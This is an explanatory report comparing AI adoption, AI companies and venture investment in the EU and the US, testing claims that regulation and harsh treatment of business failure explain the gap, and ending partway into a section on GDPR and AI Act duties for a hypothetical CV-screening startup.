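# Regulation, attitudes to business failure and the gap in AI adoption and investment between Europe and the United States

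## What is claimed about Europe, regulation and failure?

Companies in the United States have built most of the world's leading AI models, and they raise far more money than companies in the European Union. ("Europe" here means the EU unless the text names a country outside it.) Politicians, investors and founders often explain this by saying that Europe regulates technology too heavily and punishes people whose businesses fail.

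In an April 2024 interview with the Financial Times, Nicolai Tangen gave both regulation and attitudes to failure as reasons for the gap between Europe and the United States. Tangen runs Norges Bank Investment Management, the $1.6 trillion fund that invests Norway's oil and gas revenue. Pringle, in *‘Americans just work harder’ than Europeans*, quotes him: "You go bust in America, you get another chance. In Europe, you're dead." Tangen also said that America has a lot of AI and no regulation, while Europe has no AI and a lot of regulation. He added that he was not calling this good.

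Tangen's fund held almost half its assets in the US, up from just under 30% a decade earlier, so in making the comparison he was also explaining his own portfolio, though one could equally say that he had invested according to his views. He also said that Americans work harder. Pringle found that the average working week was 38 hours in the US and 37.5 in the EU, a difference too small to explain the success of a company like OpenAI, although more Americans work very long weeks.

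American politicians also blame regulation. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in early 2025 that the EU was "late to the race" because its digital regulation had held technology back.

### Draghi's diagnosis and Bradford's objection

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) for the European Commission. He traced most of the productivity gap with the US to digital technology. Outside the main information and communication sectors, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the US and 0.6% in ten EU countries between 2000 and 2019. Including the rest of the EU removes most or all of that difference. Draghi argued that Europe produces so few large technology firms partly because young companies expanding beyond their home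 country face different national rules, around 100 EU laws focused on technology, and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Often only large firms, many of them foreign, can afford to comply. Risk capital is also scarce, but Draghi attributed this partly to weak demand from companies with poor growth prospects.

In Draghi's account, "too much regulation" means both that rules are too strict and that they vary too much between countries. A single strict EU-wide law could reduce the variation while making the strictness worse. Two days after the report's publication, the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) agreed with most of the diagnosis, including the high compliance costs, but found the remedies less convincing.

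Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that digital regulation is not the main reason Europe lacks technology giants. She attributes the lack mainly to a fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy law, and immigration policy that does too little to attract foreign talent.

Her best argument is that light rules were not enough to give Europe its own Google by 2010. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but the Commission did not open its first antitrust investigation into Google until 2010. Before then, EU law on platforms' liability for what users post closely resembled American law.

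This shows that light regulation was not sufficient, but heavy regulation could still be harmful. Not everyone agrees that the early rules were light. Bradford cites two legal scholars who disagree, Anupam Chander and Tal Zarsky, who blame European privacy law for holding back internet companies. Zarsky wrote that if the whole world had lived under the EU's 1995 data protection directive, there might have been no Facebook, Gmail or Amazon.

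Bradford also points out that EU rules have mostly affected large American companies, which kept innovating. This argument seems weaker, since Draghi's complaint is about young companies that, unlike Google, cannot afford the lawyers. Her reply on fragmentation is better. She argues that without the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, Europe would have 27 national privacy laws rather than none. That is probably right, though the EU could also have passed one lighter law. She wrote in 2024 that it was too early for firm conclusions about AI rules.

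Bradford, one of the best-known defenders of European digital rules, includes punitive bankruptcy law in her list of causes. She rejects Tangen's claim about regulation but largely accepts his claim about failure, so the two claims need to be tested separately.

### The claim in late 2026

Founders and executives were still making this argument in November 2026, when a group of 59 released an open letter to EU leaders, The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn*, reports that the signatories include the chief executives of the AI companies ElevenLabs, Lovable and DeepL, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the economist Philippe Aghion. Under the heading "Simplification over Suffocation", they ask for a "28th regime", which would let a company incorporate once and follow one set of rules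 in every member state. They also want a dedicated AI allocation in the EU's 2028–2034 budget, and for current EU spending on IT to go to European AI providers, which could include companies that some of the signatories run.

Amazon makes a similar claim, though its interest is different. Yasmin and Sophia (2026), in *Europe risks startup exodus*, interviewed Tanuja Randery, who heads Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. She said European businesses report that they could spend "as much as 40 cents to every euro" on compliance instead of technology. It is unclear what total the 40 cents is a share of. The figure is also the upper end of what customers told a company that sells cloud computing and AI, and Amazon might earn any money they moved from compliance to technology. She may still be right, but the figure should not be treated as a measurement.

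### Three outcomes and three kinds of rule

Tangen's "no AI" could refer to using AI, building a business on it, or training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A Portuguese shoemaker that answers customers with an American chatbot is using AI. A Swedish startup that sells coding software is building a business on AI, possibly using somebody else's model. Training a frontier model takes enormous sums, and only a handful of companies attempt it. *The start-up challenge in Europe* (Klement, 2026) compares the largest venture round ever raised in Europe, $3.5 billion for the French developer Mistral, with the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026.

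A region can lag in frontier AI investment and still do well at using AI. Jonathan Dupont and Rafi Pollack-Joyce argue in Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* that no country outside the US and China is likely to build a frontier lab that wins significant market share for the foreseeable future. They find it much less clear that Europe lags in using AI. They also estimate that 13 American technology giants account for only about a fifth of the gap in labour productivity. This estimate and Draghi's finding could both be correct, despite appearing to conflict, because he decomposed growth across whole sectors, while they estimate 13 companies' share of the present gap.

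Startup growth and AI use by ordinary businesses share some causes. Draghi argues that barriers between national markets keep companies small, and small companies adopt AI less. In 2023, 30% of large EU businesses used AI, compared with 7% of small and medium-sized ones. Barriers that stop startups from growing might therefore also slow AI adoption at firms with no connection to venture capital.

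"Regulation" also covers different kinds of law. Digital rules, such as the GDPR and the AI Act (the EU's 2024 law on AI systems and models), apply to data and products, and companies bear much of the cost before they have sold anything. Employment protection law sets when a firm may dismiss staff and at what cost, so it matters most when a project ends. Insolvency law governs what happens when a company or person cannot pay their debts, including how long a bankrupt person waits for discharge, the legal release from remaining debts.

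These laws affect different people. A large bank that shuts down an AI project may owe months of severance without being at risk of bankruptcy. Bankruptcy law matters more to a founder who borrowed against her house and may have no employees. Tangen's "go bust" describes the founder's failure, but cancelled projects like the bank's are failures too, and perhaps more common. Repealing the AI Act would not reduce the bank's severance bill or the founder's debt.

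### Why venture investors need cheap failures and huge successes

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for a share of ownership. The most a bank can get back from a loan is the money it lent plus interest, so it avoids companies that will probably fail. A venture investor's share keeps gaining value as a successful company grows, so the investor can accept a high chance of losing the whole investment. Bradford cites an estimate that 70% of venture-backed startups fail.

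Investors usually fund a company in stages, typically a seed round followed by Series A, Series B and so on. Before each stage, they look at what the company has achieved and decide whether to continue. Staging limits the loss on a bad idea, provided that stopping is cheap.

In a hypothetical example, an investor backs ten startups, each of which needs €1 million to test its idea and €9 million more to expand. Seven fail the test, two expand and each return only the €10 million they cost, and one returns €280 million. The investor spends €37 million on ten tests and three expansions and gets back €300 million, about eight times the outlay. If the most successful company had returned nothing, the investor would have got back only €20 million and lost nearly half the money. Real failures are harder to identify early, but the dependence on one company is realistic.

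Now change the example in the ways that critics of Europe have in mind:

| Case | Outlay | Money returned | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap failure, large success | €37m | €300m | 8.1 |
| Each failure costs €3m more to close | €58m | €300m | 5.2 |
| Winner returns only €50m | €37m | €70m | 1.9 |
| Both | €58m | €70m | 1.2 |

With these numbers, a ceiling on the winner reduces the return much more than costly failure does, and together they nearly eliminate it. But if every closure cost €20 million, failure would be the bigger problem. This arithmetic therefore doesn't establish which handicap matters more in Europe, but it shows why an investor might care about market size at least as much as about bankruptcy.

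### Culture or institutions?

When people say that Europe punishes failure, they may mean its culture, meaning shared attitudes such as contempt for bankrupts or a dislike of risk. Or they may mean institutions that make failure more damaging, such as a long wait for discharge from bankruptcy or a large severance bill. Parliaments can change these institutions fairly quickly, but nobody knows how to change attitudes by law.

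Bradford treats bankruptcy law and attitudes to failure as separate contributors to the gap, but her evidence shows how hard they are to separate. In one survey she cites, 50% of Europeans named insolvency as the greatest risk of starting a business, against 30% of Americans. The difference may reflect temperament, or Europeans may correctly understand that their laws would keep them in debt for longer. Her most famous example of American tolerance is Steve Jobs, whom Apple fired in 1985 and took back in 1997. His return is some evidence about the stigma of failure, but not about bankruptcy law, because he had not gone bankrupt.

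Bankruptcy law and attitudes to failure can also shape each other. Voters who despise bankrupts will probably elect legislators who treat them harshly, and people who see a neighbour still repaying a failed company's debts learn to be careful. Sometimes a law has practical origins. Bradford traces the debtor-friendly American approach partly to 19th-century railroads, whose creditors would have gained little by tearing up the track to sell the steel. Forgiving attitudes may have come later, or at least grown stronger, because the law was already forgiving.

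An investor who backs a failed founder again may be responding to the odds rather than being unusually generous. If seven in ten startups fail, one failure is weak evidence about the founder. In a country where the law deters all but the safest ventures, failures are rarer and each one looks worse. Stigma would then be a reasonable inference from the circumstances, and it could fade after a change in the law even if people's values stayed the same.

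### What would count as evidence

Europe and the US differ in language, market size, capital markets, labour law and much else, so comparing the two totals cannot show which difference caused the gap.

The AI Act became law in 2024, so it cannot by itself have caused the lag in AI that Draghi described that September, although investors may have anticipated the law. Timing can rule out some explanations in this way, but it is less useful for proving a cause, because interest rates and the technology change in the same years as regulation.

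Comparing countries under the same rules is a better test. The GDPR applies throughout the EU, so if Danish firms use far more AI than Romanian ones, its text is not the reason. National authorities may apply it differently, though, and Draghi complains about governments that add their own requirements. The US also has gaps in AI use under a common federal law. Using data from the AI company Anthropic, Dupont and Pollack-Joyce find that California, New York and Washington DC are extending their lead, while EU countries look more like middle America.

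Reforms that affect some firms and not others come closest to an experiment. Researchers measure the change among affected firms and subtract the change among unaffected ones over the same period. If AI hiring rises by 12% among affected firms and 9% among the rest, the estimated effect is three percentage points, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have moved together. *Efficient Bankruptcy Bargaining Power and AI Innovation* uses this kind of comparison and finds that, after bankruptcy became more efficient, the more affected firms borrowed more and hired more AI workers than the less affected ones. This supports a link between insolvency law and risk-taking on AI inside firms, but it does not show how the law affects founders who have mortgaged their homes.

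Findings about the effect of insolvency law can depend on the method used. Bradford cites work by John Armour, who compared the US with ten European jurisdictions and concluded that harsh personal insolvency law discourages risky entrepreneurship. She also cites a study of a bankruptcy reform in Finland, which found no effect. The Finnish researchers compared the country with a weighted blend of others that resembled it before the reform, which removes many of the fixed differences that can distort comparisons between countries. But a study of one reform in one small country can easily miss a modest effect.

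These tests have to be adapted to each claim. For digital rules, good evidence would be a company that launches the same product on time elsewhere but late in the EU. For labour law, it would be firms that invest less in risky projects where dismissal costs more, especially in industries that often have to shed staff. For culture, it would be people who behave differently under the same law. Frontier investment is the hardest to test because there are too few companies for statistics to help much, so one has to look at particular decisions and where the money came from.

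Surveys of intentions are weak evidence for any of this. *'Europtimism' clashes with 1 in 3 founders wanting out* (Dembinski, 2026) reports that one in three European founders is considering leaving, and in the AWS survey nearly four in ten startups would consider it. Actual moves are more informative. Draghi counted 147 startups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a valuation above $1 billion, of which 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the US. But this count doesn't show why they moved. Randery said startups were reconsidering where to locate because they wanted more funding and support.

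## How large are the gaps in AI use, AI companies and investment?

In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in six European countries. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. The figures come from *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed workers in every country in the same weeks, using the same question. Most other comparisons of AI use combine surveys that asked different questions.

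### Workers

The five economists surveyed adults in the US, Germany, the UK, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, all of whom had been at work in the previous week. They collected about 5,000 responses per country in May and June 2025, and about 3,000 per country in January and February 2026. Respondents read a short definition of generative AI, with examples, and then said whether they used it for their job. Those who did reported how often and for how long they had used it in the previous week.

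A commercial company recruited the respondents online, so the samples are not random. The economists weighted the answers to match each country's workforce on a range of demographic traits. The industry mix in the results also resembles that in government surveys, although the economists did not try to match it. People who answer online surveys for money may still be keener on new technology than their colleagues, but that would explain the gap only if it were more true of Americans than of Europeans.

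The UK had the highest European rate, at 36%, just ahead of Sweden and the Netherlands. Italy had the lowest, at 26%. Desmarais's *Why is Europe falling behind the US on AI adoption at work?* gives 31% for Germany and 28% for France. The 32% matches a simple average of the six countries, which gives Sweden the same weight as Germany and includes the UK. Without the UK, it would be about 31%. The survey also left out eastern Europe, where firms use AI much less, so the rate for the whole EU is probably lower still.

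The gap in hours is wider than the gap in users. American workers spent 5.2% of their working time using generative AI, or about two hours in a 40-hour week, counting non-users as zero. The US share was roughly double that in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than triple that in Germany, France and Italy. These estimates are rough because respondents chose from bands such as "1-4 hours" a day, which the economists counted as two and a half hours. But they used the same bands in every country, so the ranking of countries is more reliable than the exact percentages.

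The gap is also widening. In the roughly eight months between the two surveys, the American rate rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the rates in Germany, France and Italy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

Americans are 18% to 68% more likely than people in the six European countries to use generative AI in their jobs, but only 11% to 41% more likely to use it in their private lives. Some of the gap at work therefore seems specific to workplaces. A little over half of the gap at work reflects differences in the mix of workers, industries and firm sizes.

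### Firms

Official surveys of firms are much harder to compare, because the EU and the US ask different questions.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, coordinates a yearly survey of firms with at least ten employees. In 2025, the survey covered 157,000 firms. The respondent, ideally the person in charge of IT, sees a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition, image recognition and software that generates text. A firm that uses any of the eight counts as an AI user, and its respondent then reports what the firm uses AI for.

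The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey includes employers of every size. Until late 2025, it measured AI use with a single yes-or-no question about whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no.

Production was therefore the only purpose that both surveys covered. Bick and colleagues found that 7% of American firms used AI for production in early 2025, against 4% of firms in the EU. Among the European countries with data, only Sweden and Austria had a higher rate than the US.

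In early 2025, 20% of EU businesses used AI for any business purpose, up from 8% in 2023. Part of the increase in the last year may come from a change in the survey, since Eurostat added software that generates pictures, video and sound to its list of AI technologies in 2025. Use also varies widely between countries. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives Eurostat figures of 42% in Denmark, 37.8% in Finland and 35% in Sweden, but 8.5% in Bulgaria, 8.4% in Poland and 5.2% in Romania. Danish firms are about eight times as likely to use AI as Romanian ones, a far bigger difference than any plausible gap between the EU average and the US.

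### Where the American 34% comes from

Journalists have often compared the EU's 20% with an American figure of 34%, which did not come from asking American firms. Desmarais made this comparison, though she correctly called the 34% an estimate.

Bick and colleagues used European data to project the share of American firms that use AI for any purpose. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production, and countries that rank high on one measure tend to rank high on the other (the correlation is 0.86). The researchers applied the European relationship to the American production rate of 7% and got 34%. The projection assumes that American firms divide their AI use between production and other purposes in the same way as European firms.

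In November 2025, the US Census Bureau broadened its survey question on AI use from "producing goods or services" to "any of its business functions". The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%. If production use and overall use were related as they are in Europe, the rate would have risen to about 45%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

They think the new American question still misses a lot of AI use. A manager who sees "speech recognition" on a list may remember the software that transcribes meetings, but may not think of it when asked a general question about AI. The American survey also covers only the last two weeks and does not specify who at the firm should answer. The Census Bureau has twice run longer supplements with detailed lists of technologies or business functions. Both produced higher rates than the single question, which supports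 this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that some American firms read the old question loosely and counted a chatbot in the marketing department as part of "producing services". The new wording would then add little, and both the 7% and the 34% would be too high for a fair comparison with Europe. Bick and colleagues believe that the Census Bureau's testing supports their narrower reading of the old question. They may be right, but the broader wording raised the American rate by a factor of 1.7, whereas the European data suggested a factor of five. The missing list of technologies may not explain all of that difference, so the 34% should not be quoted as a measurement.

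### How firm size changes the answer

The Census Bureau includes firms with fewer than ten employees and Eurostat leaves them out, but this explains little of the low American rate. Although most firms are tiny and tiny firms use AI less, removing the smallest firms from the American data makes little difference, according to the St. Louis Fed post.

Weighting matters much more. Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. In the same survey, the rate was 32% when each firm was weighted by its number of employees.

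Large firms use AI more than small ones on both continents. In the US, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in spring 2026, compared with 19.8% of all firms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In Europe, *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that smaller firms lagged behind larger ones in every country studied. But IO+'s *AI usage soars in European companies* reports that over 41% of large EU firms used AI in Eurostat's 2024 survey. Taken literally, these figures put Europe's large firms in 2024 ahead of America's in 2026. That is hard to believe given what workers report, and it is another sign that the American survey question produces lower answers.

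### The newest figures, and surveys that cover both sides

American businesses' use of AI has kept rising under the new wording. In the latest Census figures, which the investment bank Goldman Sachs published in December 2026, 25.0% of business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

Eurostat does not appear to have published its EU average for 2026 yet. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that Finland's rate rose 17 percentage points in one year to 55%, and that it was 83% among firms with at least 100 employees. Finland was already one of the EU's leaders, so its growth may not be typical, but the EU's 20% is out of date. That figure is from early 2025, while the American 25% is from late 2026 and is based on a different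 question, so the two are not directly comparable.

Surveys that ask European and American firms the same question avoid most of these problems. In 2025, the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lending bank, surveyed more than 12,000 EU firms and over 800 American ones. According to the EIB's *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition and match US companies* (2025), 37% of the EU firms used generative AI, against 36% of the American firms. With so few American firms in the sample, the survey could easily have missed a true gap of a few points in either direction, but it would probably have detected a large American lead.

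However, the same survey found that 81% of American firms that use AI used it in more than two activities, compared with 55% of European ones, according to European Business Magazine. This gap may reconcile the bank's result with the worker surveys. A firm where one department uses ChatGPT and a firm where everyone does each count as one AI user, so two regions can have equal numbers of firms using AI but very different numbers of workers using it.

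Executives report much higher AI use than official surveys do. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The rate was 78% in the US and 65% in Germany, while Eurostat's figure for Germany was 26%. Bick and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference: large firms seem to be overrepresented, at least in the American sample, and the executives answered questions about their own AI use first, which may have influenced their answers about the firm. If both problems affect the two countries equally, American firms are about a fifth more likely than German ones to use AI.

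| What firms were asked | Date | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you use AI to produce goods or services? | Early 2025 | 7% | 4% |
| Do you use any of eight listed AI technologies? | Early 2025 | Not asked (34% projected) | 20% |
| Have you used AI in any business function in the last two weeks? | November 2025 | 17% | Not asked |
| The same question | Latest, published December 2026 | 25% | Not asked |
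| Do you use generative AI? (EIB) | 2025 | 36% | 37% |

### AI companies and their paying customers

The gap is wider among companies that sell AI products. In *Europe vs the US*, Rama (2026) used data from the payments company Stripe to compare AI application companies, which build products on AI models without training their own. The American companies on Stripe have earned about seven times as much revenue as those in the EU, and 15 times as much as those in the UK.

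The American economy is also about 1.5 times the size of the EU's and about eight times the size of the UK's. Relative to GDP, American revenue is therefore about five times the EU's and about twice the UK's.

Most of the difference comes from the number of companies. The US has roughly five times as many as Europe, and the average American company is only about 50% larger. American and European companies are about equally likely to reach $100,000 in revenue. But a year after joining Stripe, close to 0.5% of the American companies had passed $1 million, compared with 0.2% in Europe. Venture investors depend on these rare companies for their returns.

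Other data also show the UK closer to the US than the EU is. *The AI Weekly* (2026), compiled by the bank MUFG, lists 1,073 AI start-ups in the US, 116 in the UK, 67 in Germany and 59 in France. Relative to GDP, the US has only about 15% more AI start-ups than the UK by this count. The criteria must be narrow, since Stripe alone serves tens of thousands of AI companies.

Rama also used Stripe's data to compare who pays for 34 popular consumer AI tools, and found that the share of people paying in the EU was about 60% of the American share. Few people pay anywhere, so the gap is only a few percentage points. The UK share was almost the same as the American one. Europeans who did pay spent at least as much as Americans who did, although Rama notes that these Europeans may be unusually enthusiastic early adopters. When free use is included, close to half of consumers in both the US and the EU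 use AI.

All these figures cover only businesses that use Stripe and the payments that go through it. Stripe says it serves nearly 90% of the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, but this does not show that it covers smaller European companies as fully as smaller American ones. If European founders use other payment providers more often than American founders do, Rama's comparison understates the size of their sector. Companies that Europeans founded and later moved to San Francisco probably count as American. The figures may also leave out purchases through phone app stores, and it is hard to know whether that favours Europe or the United States.

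The gap is almost total among companies that train their own models. When Rama wrote in October 2026, neither of two leading rankings, by Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, had a European model in its top 20.

### Venture capital

AI companies worldwide raised $258.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, 61% of all venture investment, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). Companies in the US received about three-quarters of this, or $194 billion. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* puts the EU total at $15.8 billion. The UK received about as much as the whole EU, according to Szczepanski's *Europe falls behind in the global race for AI venture capital* (2026).

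Adjusting for size changes the picture for the UK much more than for the EU:

| AI venture capital received, 2025 | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $194bn | $15.8bn | About $16bn |
| Per head | About $570 | About $35 | About $230 |
| Relative to GDP (US = 100) | 100 | 12 | About 65 |

The figures per head assume populations of about 340 million in the US, 450 million in the EU and 69 million in the UK, and the last row uses Rama's ratios for GDP. Relative to GDP, the UK figure is closer to that of the US than to that of the EU. Per head, UK companies raised less than half as much as American ones, but more than six times as much as those in the EU.

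A few huge deals account for much of the American total. The largest was probably OpenAI's round of March 2025, which the data aggregator NeuronFeed puts at $40 billion. Subtracting the full amount leaves the US with $154 billion, still nearly ten times the EU total, or about six and a half times relative to GDP. This adjustment favors Europe, because it removes the biggest American deal and no European ones.

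NeuronFeed estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have received about 58% of the funding disclosed to date by the 220 American AI companies it tracks. If the two took the same share of the American total in 2025, which is only a guess, other American AI companies raised about $81 billion. That is five times what the EU raised, or a little over three times as much relative to GDP. The largest deals may therefore account for more than half of the American total, but removing them would still leave a large gap.

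The gap existed before these deals. According to the MUFG compilation, AI companies attracted $598 billion in the US, $73 billion in the EU and $39 billion in the UK from 2012 to 2024. The American total was about eight times the EU's over that period, compared with 12 times in 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *72% of AI Venture Capital Goes to the U.S* (2025) reports that American companies' share of the world's AI venture capital rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 72% in the first nine months of 2025.

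Full totals for 2026 are not available yet, but the gap has almost certainly grown. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, nearly eight times what all the AI companies in the EU raised in 2025.

Estimates of venture capital investment in AI vary with the database and with what qualifies as an AI company. Ara's *AI already concentrates more than 60% of global investment in start-ups* reports a count for 2025 of €18 billion for the UK and more than €8 billion for Germany. The German figure alone is over half of the OECD's figure for the entire EU. Some reports also group the money by where the investors are based. The OECD attributes $124 billion to American investors and $20.7 billion to British ones, but these figures don't show how much companies in those countries received. These differences could change the EU's total substantially, but they are too small to close a gap of 12 to one.

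### Spending on chips and data centres

Venture capital figures exclude most of what established companies spend from revenue or borrowing, including the cost of most data centres. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level. That increase equals 2.1% of American GDP and is more than three times the venture capital that American AI companies raised in 2025.

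The nearest European comparison covers all private investment. *US-Europe Investment Gap Widens Due to AI Surge* (Chandler, 2026) reports a forecast by the research company Oxford Economics that, after inflation, private investment will grow by 40% in the US between 2021 and the end of 2027, compared with an average of just under 12% in France, Germany, Italy and the UK. Without AI, American business investment would have fallen since late 2024, so AI seems to explain most of the recent divergence, though not necessarily any that came before. Rama notes that the US has more data-centre capacity than the next 14 countries combined.

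### Large and small gaps

The table lists the gaps between the United States and the EU roughly from smallest to largest. A value of 2 means the American figure is twice the European one. The worker figures cover five EU countries, and the Stripe figures cover only Stripe's customers.

| Measure | US ÷ EU | US ÷ UK | Gap with the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per consumer who pays for AI (Stripe) | 1 or slightly less | 1 or slightly less | None |
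| Firms using generative AI, 2025 (EIB) | 1 | No figure | None |
| Workers using generative AI in their jobs, early 2026 | 1.2 to 1.7 | 1.2 | Small to moderate |
| Consumers who pay for AI (Stripe) | 1.7 | 1 | Moderate |
| Firms using AI in production, early 2025 | Almost 2 | No figure | Moderate |
| Share of working hours spent using generative AI, early 2026 | 2 to more than 3 | 2 | Fairly large |
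| Revenue of AI application companies, relative to GDP (Stripe) | 5 | 2 | Large |
| AI venture capital without OpenAI's $40bn round, relative to GDP, 2025 | 6.5 | About 1.2 | Large |
| All AI venture capital, relative to GDP, 2025 | 8 | About 1.5 | Very large |
| Models in the global top 20, October 2026 | EU has none | UK has none | Nearly total |

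## How do European and American rules, and public attitudes to them, differ?

A hypothetical startup with 20 employees sells software for screening job applicants. An employer uploads a few hundred CVs, the software scores each one against the job description, and a recruiter interviews the people with the highest scores. The startup trained the software on old applications that customers supplied, and runs it on a general-purpose language model rented from a much larger company.

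In the EU, the startup has duties under a data protection law and an AI law even if nobody complains. In the US, most of its legal risk comes from lawsuits, and its other duties vary by state.

### The GDPR

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including every CV. A company needs one of six legal grounds to process such information, and for training AI the most realistic is usually "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the company must have a lawful purpose and need the data to achieve it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, accepted in December 2024 that AI developers can use this ground, but each case must be assessed individually. Somebody who applied to a bakery in 2021 would hardly expect her CV to train commercial software, which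 counts against the startup.

When the startup scores CVs on an employer's instructions, the employer carries most of the responsibility. If the startup reuses those CVs to improve its own product, it needs its own legal basis and normally has to inform the applicants. CVs can also reveal a disability, religion or trade union membership, and the GDPR forbids companies to process such data unless one of a few listed exceptions applies.

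The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect people. An employer may not avoid this restriction by having a recruiter make the final choice. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. An employer that considers only the applicants with the ten highest scores seems to be in much the same position.

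Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act

The AI Act bans some practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires certain other systems to disclose that they are AI, and sets no rules for the rest. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. It also lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces. The Commission applies this ban to recruitment too, so the startup cannot sell a feature that infers enthusiasm from a candidate's face.

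The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software by what it is for, so the startup cannot avoid the high-risk label just because a human makes the final choice. Software that scores or ranks applicants is high-risk. The law exempts narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting CVs to one file format. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of requirements is also exempt, unless it comes up with the requirements itself.

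The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check that the training data are suitable and representative, and write technical documentation. The software has to keep logs and let a person oversee and override it. The provider also has to run a quality management system, register the product in an EU database, and keep monitoring it after the sale. For software that screens job applicants, the provider certifies compliance itself, without an outside inspector. Employers that use the software have to tell applicants about it and assign competent people to oversee it.

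Companies that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a startup with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. Such a startup would probably worry more about the paperwork than the fine.

The company that trained the underlying language model has other duties, which began to apply in August 2025. It has to document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most powerful models also need safety testing, protection against theft and a system for reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. American companies that offer models in the EU have the same duties as European ones. Under Commission guidance, the startup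 would generally take on such duties only if it modified the model using about a third as much computing power as the original training took.

The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law of 2022, applies only to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers, so it does not bind the startup. Microsoft is a gatekeeper, and the Commission has designated its network LinkedIn as a service that the law covers. LinkedIn must not favour Microsoft's own products in its rankings, and a business that uses LinkedIn can demand the data its activity there generates or authorise another company to collect them. The screening startup might therefore gain from this law, a possibility that people can overlook when they count every EU digital law as a burden on every company.

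### The 2026 delay

The duties for stand-alone high-risk software were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first original deadline.

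| Date | AI Act rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including most disclosure duties |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV screening |
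| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data are. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. In the amending regulation, the EU acknowledges that the burden was "heavier than expected".

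In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only delay the Act's requirements. She had already criticised the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems, and she is mostly right that the amendment doesn't fix this. Risk management, documentation and human oversight are all still required, so a startup that found these requirements too heavy in 2026 will find them only slightly lighter in 2027.

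The amendment lightens some duties, though the savings are small compared with the Act's main duties. All small and medium-sized companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could use before. Companies must now "support" their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure it. Employers may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, which the Act previously allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do.

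The treatment of products already on the market may be a bigger concession. If the startup sells its software before December 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. That gives it a reason to launch early and then avoid improving the product. The exemption is valuable for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but it may not last long for AI software, which changes often.

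The law firm Steptoe notes that the bans and the duties for general-purpose models continued to apply throughout the delay. Frontier developers therefore got much less relief than sellers of hiring software.

### Where the GDPR changes stand

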